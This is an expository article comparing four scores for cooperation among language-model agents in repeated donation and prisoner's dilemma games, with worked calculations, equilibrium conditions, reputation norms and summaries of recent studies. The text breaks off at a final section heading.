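# Scoring Cooperation among Language-Model Agents: Cooperation Ratio, Image Score, Reward per Round and Discounted Return

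## The repeated donation game and the four scores

The repeated donation game is a simple model of helping that biologists and economists have used for decades and computer scientists have recently adopted. Members of a group meet in pairs. At each meeting, one member, the donor, can give up a small amount so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger one, or can decline and lose nothing. In recent experiments the players are language-model agents, which are programs that describe the situation in words to a model such as GPT-4o Mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 and carry out the choice it returns. Researchers run these experiments because people and companies have begun to hand tasks to agents, which will have to deal with other people's agents, and their interests will not always match.

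Each run of the game produces a log of who gave to whom, and this section covers four of the scores researchers use to summarize it. The cooperation ratio is the share of decisions in which agents gave. The image score is the number of times an agent has given minus the number of times it has refused. The reward per round is average earnings, and the discounted return is total earnings with later ones counted for less. These scores can lead to different judgments of the same run, so choosing one as the main result means taking a position on what a good outcome is.

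### Giving to someone who cannot repay

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* introduces the game with an example of blood donation. John and Bill each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. A donor loses c and the recipient gains b, where b is larger than c. If both donate, each gains b − c, and if neither does, both get 0. Each man is better off by c if he doesn't donate, whatever the other does, so if both act only in their own interest, they get 0 instead of b − c. Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

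In the version of the game that most of the reputation literature uses, only one of the two players, the donor, acts at each meeting. The donor either cooperates, giving up c units so that the recipient gains b, or defects, giving nothing. If c = 1 and b = 5, each gift raises the group's total payoff by 4 units and lowers the donor's by 1, so a selfish donor who considers only the current meeting has no reason to give.

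Repetition can give players a reason to help each other in two ways. Under direct reciprocity, I help you because you helped me or because you may help me next time, so the two of us have to meet again. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* studies this case, with two players who face each other for many rounds and choose simultaneously. This two-player game has the same name as the group game but is distinct from it. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, set out a framework in which the same two individuals never need to meet again. Instead, third parties learn of the donor's behavior through its reputation and treat it accordingly when it later needs help.

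Third parties turn an act into a reputation by applying the group's social norm, the rule that assigns good or bad standing to actions. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation (2025)* has every bystander label the donor good or bad after each meeting. It looks at three strategies: always give, never give, and give only to those with a good label, which makes a good label valuable.

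Researchers ran this kind of game with people long before they ran it with language models. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski with eight groups of ten Swiss students. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the receiver 4. The students played under pseudonyms, knew that the person they helped could not repay them, and saw the receiver's earlier choices before deciding. In each of six rounds, every student was donor once and receiver once. The main experiment with language models also rules out direct repayment and gives each player equal numbers of turns as donor and receiver.

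### How a language model comes to play

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the game with language models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* and reported all four scores. The models take in only text, so the researchers had to write out the whole game for them.

The prompt first describes the model as a "self-interested, far-sighted, rational agent" whose utility is only its own expected payoff. It then gives the cost and benefit of donating, the rule that the same pair never meets twice, and the length of the game. When an agent is the donor, the prompt adds its name and its partner's name, the resources each of them holds, a record of the agent's own past interactions and, in some runs, a public log of messages about everyone's past behaviour. The stated objective is to maximise the agent's own discounted reward over the remaining rounds. The model has to answer in a fixed format with a short justification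 and one word, "cooperate" or "defect". Ordinary software reads the word, adjusts the agents' resources, adds the event to the agent's memory and assembles the next prompt, which contains all the information the agent has about earlier rounds.

Zhu and colleagues stress that this objective does not prescribe cooperation, reputation-tracking or any norm, so an agent that gives must have come to do so on its own. That is largely fair, but the agents did get some help. In runs with public messages, the rules include a remark that future agents may act on past messages, which is a fairly strong hint. The main runs with messages also included a passage on how to look for an equilibrium, and Zhu and colleagues repeated those runs without the passage as a check.

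### The ALIGN experiment

ALIGN, short for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network, is a set-up in which agents talk about each other. Only the donor and recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of under 150 words about the donor. Sending the message doesn't reduce the recipient's reward, and the message can be false. Every agent can read it for the rest of the game. In the comparison runs, the agents decide in the same way but have no message log, so only the donor and recipient know about a refusal.

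Nine agents play 36 game rounds of one meeting each, with b = 5 and c = 1. Nine agents form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and each pair meets exactly once, so every agent takes part in eight meetings (its own interactions). Each agent alternates between donor and recipient, taking each role four times. If everybody always gives, each agent gives up 4 and receives 20, ending with 16. If nobody gives, each ends with 0. If one agent never gives and the other eight always do, that agent ends with 20.

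Zhu and colleagues told the agents in some runs that the game would last exactly 36 rounds, and in others that it would continue indefinitely. They stopped both kinds of run after round 36 to make the results comparable. Nine agents who never meet twice can form only 36 pairs, so the "infinite" game could not have continued anyway, but the rules the agents read did not include the size of the group. Both versions were run with and without gossip, which gives four conditions.

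Eight models were tested in each condition, always with all nine agents on the same one. Four are chat models, which answer straight away: GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, LLaMA 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1 with its thinking mode off. The other four, classed in the paper as reasoning models, are o4-mini, Kimi-K2-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on, so DeepSeek-V3.1 counts twice. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, was set to 0. Each condition was repeated with five random seeds, and the scores were averaged over agents and seeds. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the results are better evidence of how the scores behave than of how today's strongest systems would play.

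The agents' discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a payoff once for each step into the future. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.99 in the main runs, and to 0.5 and to 0.1 in further runs with gossip and no announced end.

### When giving can pay

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this also holds after every possible history of play, which rules out threats that no player would carry out. Zhu and colleagues worked out when giving can be part of such an equilibrium for selfish agents.

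If the agents know that the game ends after round 36, universal defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if all agents can see everything. A good reputation has no further use in round 36, so the donor defects. Everyone can foresee this, so a good reputation is already useless in round 35, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Defection is also the only equilibrium when the game has no end but each act stays private. The recipient will never meet this donor again and nobody else knows what happened, so giving lowers the donor's payoff by c and changes nothing later. The proof assumes that other agents respond only to public information, so the result does not cover a chain reaction in which a recipient who got nothing refuses its own next partner, that partner does the same, and eventually someone refuses the first defector.

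With public information and no known end, giving can survive. Suppose that every agent follows this plan: give as long as nobody has ever refused, and after the first refusal by anyone, never give again. A donor who refuses pays nothing now and gets nothing ever after, for a total of 0. A donor who gives pays c now, receives b at its next own interaction, pays c at the one after, and so on. With each step discounted by γ, this stream is worth

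−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

The denominator is positive for any γ below 1, so giving is at least as good as refusing whenever γb ≥ c, or equivalently γ ≥ c/b. The next benefit, discounted by one step, has to at least cover the present cost. In the ALIGN experiment, c/b is 1/5, or 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the stream is worth about 198 units, against 0 for refusing. At γ = 0.1, it is worth about −0.5, so refusing is better.

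Gossip is a weaker kind of public information, since the group sees a report instead of the act. Zhu and colleagues derive the same threshold for it. Their recipients report honestly, since their reports do not affect their own income, and their donors refuse anyone reported to have refused. As written, the plan also requires a donor with a clean record to refuse a reported defector. An honest report of that refusal then ruins the donor's own record, so for γ above 0.2 the donor would do better to donate. Exempting refusals of known defectors, which the literature calls justified defection, removes this incentive.

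Even where giving can be an equilibrium, universal defection is one too, because no single agent gains by starting to give if nobody acts on the gossip. The theory shows when selfish agents could cooperate but does not predict that they will. Some of the models gave freely even in conditions where no equilibrium includes giving.

### Four scores from one log

Take one agent. Over the whole game it gave g times as donor and refused d times, and its payoffs in its k own interactions were r₁, r₂, …, rₖ, each of them −c, b or 0. Its four scores are:

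- cooperation ratio: p = g / (g + d)
- image score: g − d
- reward per round: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k
- discounted return: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

In the ALIGN experiment, g + d is 4 and k is 8, so the image score runs from −4 to +4. The reward per round runs from −0.5, for an agent that always gives and never receives, to 2.5, for one that always receives and never gives. It is exactly 2 when everybody gives. The published figure for full cooperation is also 2, which confirms that a "round" in this score is one of the agent's own interactions, since dividing an agent's total reward of 16 units by all 36 game rounds would give 0.44. The steps of the discounted return are also the agent's own interactions here, as in the equilibrium proofs.

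Now suppose that an agent starts as donor. It gives in its first, second and fourth turns as donor and refuses in its third. As recipient it receives in its first, second and fourth turns and comes away empty-handed in its third. Its eight interactions look like this:

| Own interaction | Role | Outcome | Payoff | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | donor | gives | −1 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
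| 2 | recipient | receives | +5 | +4.950 | +0.500 |
| 3 | donor | gives | −1 | −0.980 | −0.010 |
| 4 | recipient | receives | +5 | +4.851 | +0.005 |
| 5 | donor | refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | recipient | gets nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | donor | gives | −1 | −0.941 | −0.000001 |
| 8 | recipient | receives | +5 | +4.660 | +0.0000005 |
| Total | | | +12 | +11.54 | −0.505 |

The agent gave in three of four decisions, so its cooperation ratio is 0.75 and its image score is 3 − 1 = +2. It earned 12 units in eight interactions, a reward per round of 1.5. Its discounted return is 11.54 at γ = 0.99, close to the plain total because even the last payoff is still weighted at 93%. At γ = 0.1, the same decisions by the agent and its partners give a discounted return of about −0.51, because the first payoff was negative and the 5 units that came next count as only half a unit.

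The cooperation ratio and the image score depend only on what the agent did as donor, while the two earnings scores also depend on what its partners did. If the same agent had received no gifts in its four recipient turns, its ratio would still be 0.75 and its image score still +2, but its reward per round would drop to −3/8.

### Which score carries the conclusion

Papers in this literature tend to report several scores and lead with one, though hardly any argue for one score over the rest. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a model to cooperate and to persuade others to cooperate, then placed it among four untrained teammates. They led with the cooperation rate, which rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. When they moved the trained model to a survival simulation with trading, they measured the share of trades that succeeded, which was 91.5% against a baseline of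 21.6%. Zhu and colleagues use different scores for different claims in the same paper. They compare discounted returns with and without gossip to argue that gossip helps, and cooperation ratios at different values of γ to argue that patient agents cooperate more. They also report a fifth measure, the Gini coefficient, to show how unequal the agents' returns are.

These choices reflect four views of what a score should record. The cooperation ratio is the natural main score if the aim is to record what agents do, whatever the outcome. The image score is a simple record of the standing an agent has earned, which is the information its next partner has to use. The reward per round matters most to people who value cooperation for its benefits, because it measures what agents earn. The discounted return suits a stricter test, in which the experimenter gives the agents an objective and judges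 them by how well they met it.

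## The case for scoring what agents do: the cooperation ratio

The cooperation ratio requires fewer assumptions than the other three scores. The log records each decision as a single word, so calculating the ratio only requires counting. Two people with the same log should get the same ratio if they agree on what to count.

The cooperation ratio doesn't depend on the payoff scale. If an experimenter doubles both b and c, the same decisions produce twice the reward per round and twice the discounted return, but the ratio stays the same. The ratio also doesn't require a theory of reputation. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should lose standing for refusing to help a known defector (justified defection), but they can compute the ratio without settling that question.

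The cooperation ratio's biggest practical advantage is that researchers can compare it with human data. People in experiments usually play for money and models play for points, so their earnings are awkward to compare, but choosing to cooperate is the same act for both. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when the experimenters shuffled partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions, and Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%. The model figures come from trials of just 100 rounds, but with shuffled partners these two models were 60 to 70 points above the human rate, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance.

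Other recent work also uses this score for its main result. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) treats the cooperation rate as its most important measure, and Hsing and colleagues lead with a rise in the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. These rates don't all measure the same thing, though.

### What goes into the ratio

In the game that Hsing and colleagues used, five teammates discuss each round and then vote, and the cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which the majority chose to cooperate. Majority voting magnifies differences between individuals. If each of five members independently votes to cooperate with probability 0.4, the team cooperates about 32% of the time. At 0.6 it cooperates about 68% of the time, so a 20-point gap between individuals becomes a gap of about 37 points between teams. The trained agent also votes, which can raise the team's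 rate even if it persuades nobody. When Hsing and colleagues let the trained agent announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38%, so about a third of the headline rise needed no argument.

When the unit is an individual decision, there are still two ways to get a group figure. One is to pool all the decisions, and the other is to work out each agent's ratio and average those. Suppose agent A is donor ten times and gives nine times, while B and C are donors twice each and never give. Pooling gives 9/14, or 0.64. Averaging 0.9, 0 and 0 gives 0.30. The first number is the chance that a randomly chosen decision was a gift, and the second is the average generosity of the agents. If agent i has nᵢ donor turns and a ratio of pᵢ, the two are related by

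pooled ratio = average ratio + Cov(n, p) / (mean of n).

Pooling therefore gives the higher figure when the agents who act most often are also the most generous. In the ALIGN experiment every agent has four donor turns, so the covariance is zero and the choice doesn't matter. The choice can matter a lot when pairing is random or agents drop out.

Averaging over repeated runs can also hide how much the runs differ. With gossip and no announced end, the published ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.22 over five runs. The standard error of five ratios that average 0.60 can't exceed about 0.245, and it gets near that limit only if most of the ratios are close to 0 or 1. So in most runs nearly everybody gave or nearly nobody did, and runs with a ratio near 0.60 were probably rare.

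The word "rounds" is also ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues define the ratio as the fraction of rounds with cooperation. This is clear for the whole group, because each game round contains exactly one donor's decision. For a single agent, "rounds" must mean the rounds in which it is the donor. An agent that always gives does so in only half of its interactions, so counting all of them would limit its ratio to 0.50, and the published maximum is 1.00. In games where both players choose at once, a round with cooperation could mean one in which both players cooperate or one in which at least one does. If two players each cooperate half the time, independently, half of all decisions are cooperative, but both players cooperate in a quarter of the rounds and at least one does in three quarters.

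Some games don't offer a yes-or-no choice. Zhu and colleagues also ran an investment game, in which one agent can hand over any part of its resources, and they report an investment ratio for it instead. A ratio of 0.5 might mean that every agent invested half of what it had, or that half of them invested everything and the rest nothing. Differences in wealth also make the ratio harder to interpret. If an agent with 10 units invests all 10 and an agent with 90 invests 9, the average fraction is 0.55, though together they invested only 19% of what they held. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which players name a price between $2 and $5, and it isn't obvious which prices should count as cooperating. *CoopEval* scores agents mainly by payoffs.

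Finally, models sometimes give answers that the software can't read. Gao and Raffo discarded these and repeated the prompt until the model gave a valid answer. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are "cooperate", 20 are "defect" and 20 are unreadable. Leaving out the unreadable answers gives a ratio of 0.75, and counting them as defections gives 0.60. Repeating the prompt gives about 0.75 if the new answers split the way the readable ones did. But a model may well ramble most on prompts where it is about equally likely to cooperate or defect, in which case the new answers would split differently.

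### One ratio, opposite strategies

Researchers can settle all of these choices by stating a definition. The more serious objection is that even a perfectly defined ratio says little about how an agent decides. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* writes a donor's strategy as two probabilities, s_G for giving to a recipient with a good reputation and s_B for giving to one with a bad reputation. If a share x of the recipients are good, the ratio will on average be

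p = x·s_G + (1 − x)·s_B.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so very different strategies can produce the same p:

| Strategy | s_G | s_B | p if half the recipients are good | p if 90% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives at random, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives only to good recipients | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gives only to bad recipients | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The last column shows a second problem. An agent that gives only to good recipients goes from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing its strategy, because it meets more good recipients.

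In Gao and Raffo's experiment, Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and 50% with shuffled ones. People did the opposite, cooperating much less when their partners were shuffled. Averaging the two conditions hides this difference, because Phi's average is 39% and people's is about 42%.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, provide stronger evidence, because they repeated a large human experiment with the same payoffs and networks of neighbours. They tried nine open-weight models and chose a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation ratio was closest to the human one, so the match in averages partly results from that choice. On a grid where each player had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time and the agents 29%, and in both cases cooperation fell early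 and then levelled off. The ratios of individual people varied much more than those of individual agents, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.07 respectively.

The agents' decision rules differed even more from the human ones. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how likely a player was to cooperate given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had just cooperated. For players who had just cooperated, the agents' probabilities differed from the human ones by about 0.40 (root mean square error). For players who had just defected, a larger share of cooperating neighbours shifted the agents' probability of cooperating in the opposite direction from the humans'.

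An overall ratio also omits the timing of decisions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) breaks cooperation down by round in a seven-round game and finds that the strategies it labels selfish almost always defect in the last round. An agent that cooperates six times and then defects scores 0.86, the same as one that defects once in a random round.

### Conditional ratios

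A researcher can answer this objection by splitting the log before counting, with one ratio for decisions about recipients who have given and another for decisions about recipients who have refused. This amounts to estimating s_G and s_B separately. It makes the score less simple, because the researcher has to decide who counts as a giver, and each ratio is based on fewer decisions.

Some runs include no decisions about whether to help a defector. In the ALIGN experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on had a cooperation ratio of 1.00 when agents could gossip and the game had no announced end. Because no agent ever refused to give, we can't tell from the log whether an agent would give to everyone or only to agents that give. To test this, the experimenter has to add agents that defect.

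Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) do this with scripted opponents in *SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation), a set of tests built on the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In its test of direct reciprocity, five open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters play against four opponents. Each opponent cooperates with a fixed probability that depends on what both players did in the previous round. Two opponents are generous. They open by cooperating, always cooperate after the model has cooperated, and sometimes cooperate after it has defected. The other two are extortionate. They open by defecting, never cooperate after the model has defected, and cooperate only some of the time after it has cooperated. Each model plays 50 matches of 30 rounds against each opponent, which makes 6,000 decisions per model.

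Jung and colleagues compute two differences between conditional ratios:

- the gap: the cooperation rate against generous opponents minus the rate against extortionate ones
- the drop: the cooperation rate after a round in which both players cooperated minus the rate after a round in which the model cooperated and the opponent defected

| Model | Gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
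| Qwen3-8B with a reminder about the whole game | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Qwen3-8B almost always stopped cooperating after a betrayal. Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, which makes it easy to exploit. The one-sentence reminder told the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. It widened Qwen's gap from 0.53 to 0.80 and barely changed Llama's. Jung and colleagues present these two rows as results for reasoning models and instruction-tuned models in general, but each comes from a single model. The three reasoning models (Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo) differ so much that their average gap of 0.29 describes none of them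 well.

A difference between two ratios is also incomplete, because it doesn't show how high either one is. Olmo's gap of 0.02 would fit a model that always cooperates, one that never does, or one that flips a coin, so both ratios need to be reported with the gap. A wide gap also isn't always good play. Against the harsher of the two extortionate opponents, the published probabilities imply that a model that always cooperates earns about 1.9 points a round in the long run, while one that always defects, and so avoids being exploited, earns 1. The gap and the drop measure whether a model responds to how its partner treats it, but showing that it should respond requires a further argument.

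Another part of SODE is closer to the donation game. The model plays a single round against a stranger and sees the stranger's recent moves and a public score from −5 to +5. Over 1,000 trials, reasoning models cooperated with high scorers 53 percentage points more often than with low scorers, compared with 37 points for instruction-tuned models. Both groups therefore took reputation into account, including the instruction-tuned models that had barely distinguished between generous and extortionate partners.

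### One defector in the ALIGN experiment

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test in the donation game. They introduced a "greedy" agent that always defects and never posts a message, and tracked how often the other agents gave to it over successive encounters. The others cooperated with it less as its defections accumulated, and most of the gossip about it was negative. Because no pair meets twice, a donor who refused the greedy agent late in the game must have been responding to what others had reported, or to something else that had changed during the game, rather than retaliating for an earlier defection against it.

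Another possible explanation is the greedy agent's silence. Helping an agent that never posts anything earns the donor no public praise, and refusing it brings no public complaint, so a donor who noticed this might refuse even without caring about the defections. Testing a greedy agent that posts messages would help separate the two explanations. It would also help to check whether the agents kept giving to everyone else over the same rounds, since a general decline in giving would also reduce what the greedy agent received.

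The overall ratio would hide most of this. In a group of nine with one greedy agent, only 4 of the other agents' 32 decisions are about whether to help it. If the others always help each other, their ratio is 1.00 when they also always help the greedy agent and 0.875 when they never do. They would also score 0.875 if they always helped the greedy agent but refused each other four times.

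## The case for scoring an agent's record: image score and other reputation rules

A donor can refuse a defector it has never met only if it has some record of what that agent did before. Nowak and Sigmund devised the image score in 1998 as such a record. In their model, every player starts with a score of 0, and scores stay between −5 and +5. Each player has a fixed threshold, k, and gives only to recipients whose score is at least k, so a player with k = −5 gives to everyone and one with k = +6 gives to no one.

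In Nowak and Sigmund's basic simulation, a generation consists of 100 players and 125 meetings between randomly chosen pairs. Giving lowers the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Players then leave offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherit the threshold but start with a score of 0. Players with thresholds around 0 took over, and giving became the norm. Their scores reflected few decisions, since a player is donor 1.25 times on average and more than a quarter of players never get a turn. A threshold of 0 therefore mostly means helping anyone who hasn't yet refused. Cooperation didn't last forever when mutation kept supplying new thresholds. Players who gave to everyone spread through the cooperative population, defectors then exploited them, and the discriminating players had to establish themselves again.

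In Nowak and Sigmund's model, players look at the image score before they decide whether to help. In the ALIGN experiment, Zhu and colleagues calculate it from the log after the run, and agents never see it or read about it in their prompts. Every agent has four donor turns, so the average image score is the cooperation ratio on another scale. The argument for reporting it must therefore be that it shows what an agent's next partner would want to know.

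### Why refusing a defector hurts the donor

In a second 1998 paper, *The dynamics of indirect reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two values, good and bad, which makes the model easier to solve. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, use this version to work out when agents that learn from their own payoffs will keep giving. A player's latest action sets its label. The next partner sees the label with probability q and otherwise assumes the player is good.

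Suppose everyone else gives to good players and refuses bad ones. A player who refuses now saves c. At its next meeting, the partner sees the bad label with probability q and withholds b. A gift at that meeting restores the label, so the damage lasts for one meeting, and its expected value today is γqb. Giving therefore pays if

γqb > c, or γq > c/b.

With the ALIGN payoffs and γ = 0.99, q only has to exceed about 0.2, so about one partner in five needs to know the record. At γ = 0.5, two in five need to know it.

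Under image scoring, as in the ALIGN gossip plan, punishing a defector damages the punisher's own record, so whenever a player benefits from giving to a good recipient, it also benefits from giving to a bad one. A selfish player should therefore help everybody and leave the punishing to others. If everyone reasons like this, nobody refuses defectors, and defecting becomes profitable. *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Leimar and Hammerstein, 2001) raised this objection to image scoring, and *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) developed it further.

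The condition that Geng and colleagues derive doesn't answer this objection, because punishment is built into their model. The agents in their simulation always refuse bad recipients and only learn how to treat good ones. Geng and colleagues also point out that image scoring doesn't distinguish punishing a bad recipient from exploiting a good one.

In the ALIGN experiment, four of the other eight agents in a group of nine meet the greedy agent as donors. If those four refuse it and everyone otherwise gives, each of them ends with an image score of 3 − 1 = +2. The remaining four end with +4, although they never had a chance to refuse it. If the first four had given to the greedy agent, they would also have ended with +4.

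Keeping a running total instead of a label reduces the problem a little. A donor with a score of +3 can refuse a defector and still stay above a threshold of 0. But it can also refuse a good recipient and stay above the threshold, so the surplus protects donors who exploit others as well as those who punish defectors.

### Four rules for judging a donor

The obvious repair is to take the recipient's reputation into account. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, call a rule first-order if it looks only at the donor's action, as image scoring does, and second-order if it also looks at the recipient's reputation. Three second-order rules come up again and again in this literature, and they differ from image scoring only in how they treat donors who meet a bad recipient:

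| What the donor does | Image scoring | Shunning | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Gives to a bad recipient | good | bad | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | bad | good | good |

The last row shows justified defection. Under simple standing and stern judging, it doesn't count against the donor. Under stern judging, a donor is also rated bad for helping a bad recipient. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient is rated bad whether or not it helps.

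Suppose Ann refuses Ben, who is good, and Carl then refuses Ann. Under image scoring and shunning, Carl becomes bad, so Dora should refuse Carl, which makes Dora bad, and so on. Under the other two rules, Carl stays good, so only Ann becomes bad.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* includes a population model that shows how much this matters. Each of its 100 agents always gives, never gives, or, if it is a discriminator, gives only to recipients with a good reputation. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. Gifts fail 1% of the time, and observers misremember a reputation 1% of the time. A gift's benefit to the recipient is five times its cost to the giver, as in the ALIGN experiment.

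It helps to take the discriminators alone first. Let r be the share of agents in good standing, and suppose that everyone shares the same opinions. Under image scoring, a donor meets a good recipient with probability r and gives, which earns it a good label 98.02% of the time once errors are counted. With probability 1 − r it meets a bad recipient and refuses, and then it gets a good label only by mistake, 1% of the time. In the long run

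r = 0.9802r + 0.01(1 − r),

which gives r = 0.34. Error rates of 1% are enough to put two thirds of a population of well-meaning agents in bad standing. Under simple standing and stern judging, the 0.01 becomes 0.99 and r is 0.98.

The same equations cover private opinions, where each agent judges everyone for itself and doesn't share its judgments. In the table, the first two columns of numbers come from solving the equations for discriminators only. The last column gives the published cooperation rates with shared opinions when all three strategies compete.

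| Rule | Good standing, shared opinions | Good standing, private opinions | Cooperation rate, all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Simple standing | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Stern judging | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

When agents share the same opinions of one another, stern judging does best. It probably outperforms simple standing because it judges agents that always give more harshly. Under simple standing, these agents keep a good reputation even when they give to defectors, so they can spread, and their donations help defectors survive.

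With private opinions, stern judging does much worse. If two observers disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about whoever helps or refuses that recipient, and then about that donor's next partner. The disagreement spreads until any one observer is as likely to rate an agent good as bad. Image scoring stays at 0.34 because observers need to agree only on what the donor did.

### The case for keeping it simple

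To use image scoring, an observer needs to know only whether the donor gave. To use standing, the observer also needs to know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depends on the recipient's earlier choices and on the reputations of the agents involved in them. Tracking this information takes either a good memory or a central register that everyone trusts.

Some evidence suggests that people don't manage to track standing. The Swiss students in Wedekind and Milinski's experiment gave more often to receivers who had been generous to others. This fits both image scoring and standing, since a generous player looks good under either rule. Milinski and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tried to separate the two by planting a player who never gave. Refusing that player was justified, so under standing it should not have harmed anyone's reputation. The participants'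 choices fitted image scoring better, and the researchers suggested limited working memory as a possible reason.

That explanation carries less weight for language models, which can have the whole public log in front of them at every decision. But the log is only as reliable as its entries, and in ALIGN the recipient writes the report. Under the standing rule, whether a refusal was justified depends on the recipient's own reputation, so a defector who has been refused has a strong reason to present itself as the victim. The greedy agent in the main test never posted anything, so the other agents never had to deal with this problem.

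### Which rules language models apply

The main experiment in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* used 21 models as observers. Each prompt introduces a donor and a recipient, tells the model whether it already considers the recipient good or bad, and describes how the donor helped or refused to help. The model must then call the donor "good" or "bad". The researchers filled five templates with names of different genders and regions and with different situations, such as a request for money or food. This produced 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each row of the table of rules. A model's share of "good" answers in each row gives its rule.

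When the recipient was good, nearly all the models rated giving as good and refusing as bad. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which rated donors as good almost regardless of what they did.

The models' judgements differed when the recipient was bad. Most models approved of giving to bad recipients but differed over refusing them, which puts these models somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements were very consistent and close to image scoring. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model near stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule. Within most families, newer and larger models leaned more towards simple standing, but models from the same developer could still differ widely, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

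Nearly all the models also changed their verdicts somewhat depending on the gender and apparent cultural background of the names, and more depending on the situation. They were less predictable when the prompt didn't specify what someone needed help with.

The researchers then ran each model's rule through the population model. Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced the most cooperation when opinions were shared and almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's produced a moderate amount in both cases. GPT-4o's rule looks close to simple standing but did badly even with shared opinions, because GPT-4o sometimes approved of refusing a good recipient. Even occasional approval in that case, the second row of the table, can undo the benefit of the fourth row.

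The researchers also told four of the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, and all four moved towards image scoring. In the population model, that shift makes sense if opinions are private but works against the goal if they are shared.

This evidence is limited in two ways. The population model assumes that everyone accepts the language model's judgment without question. The prompts also call for a judgment about someone else, so a model that rates refusing a defector as good might still give to one on its own turn.

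Wei and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a three-player game. Each player can pay into a common pot, which is multiplied and divided equally among the players. The models approved or disapproved of a player's choice given everyone's reputation, 50 times for each case. The prompts called the two options X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" couldn't influence the answers.

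Given only the rules of the game, both models approved of paying in and disapproved of holding back in almost every case, which is close to image scoring. In another version of the prompt, Wei and colleagues explained that the aim was to find a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free riding, and that defection can be acceptable. The models then approved of holding back more often, mostly when both other players were bad. When exactly one was bad, they approved of it in only a minority of cases. According to Wei and colleagues' analysis, this case matters most, because stable cooperation in groups requires good players to stop paying in as soon as one bad player joins.

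The two tests aren't equivalent, so this isn't necessarily a step back from the trend towards simple standing. A refusal in the donation game harms only the bad recipient, but in the three-player game it also harms an innocent third player, which is a fair reason to hesitate before approving of it.

### When the record and the reputation differ

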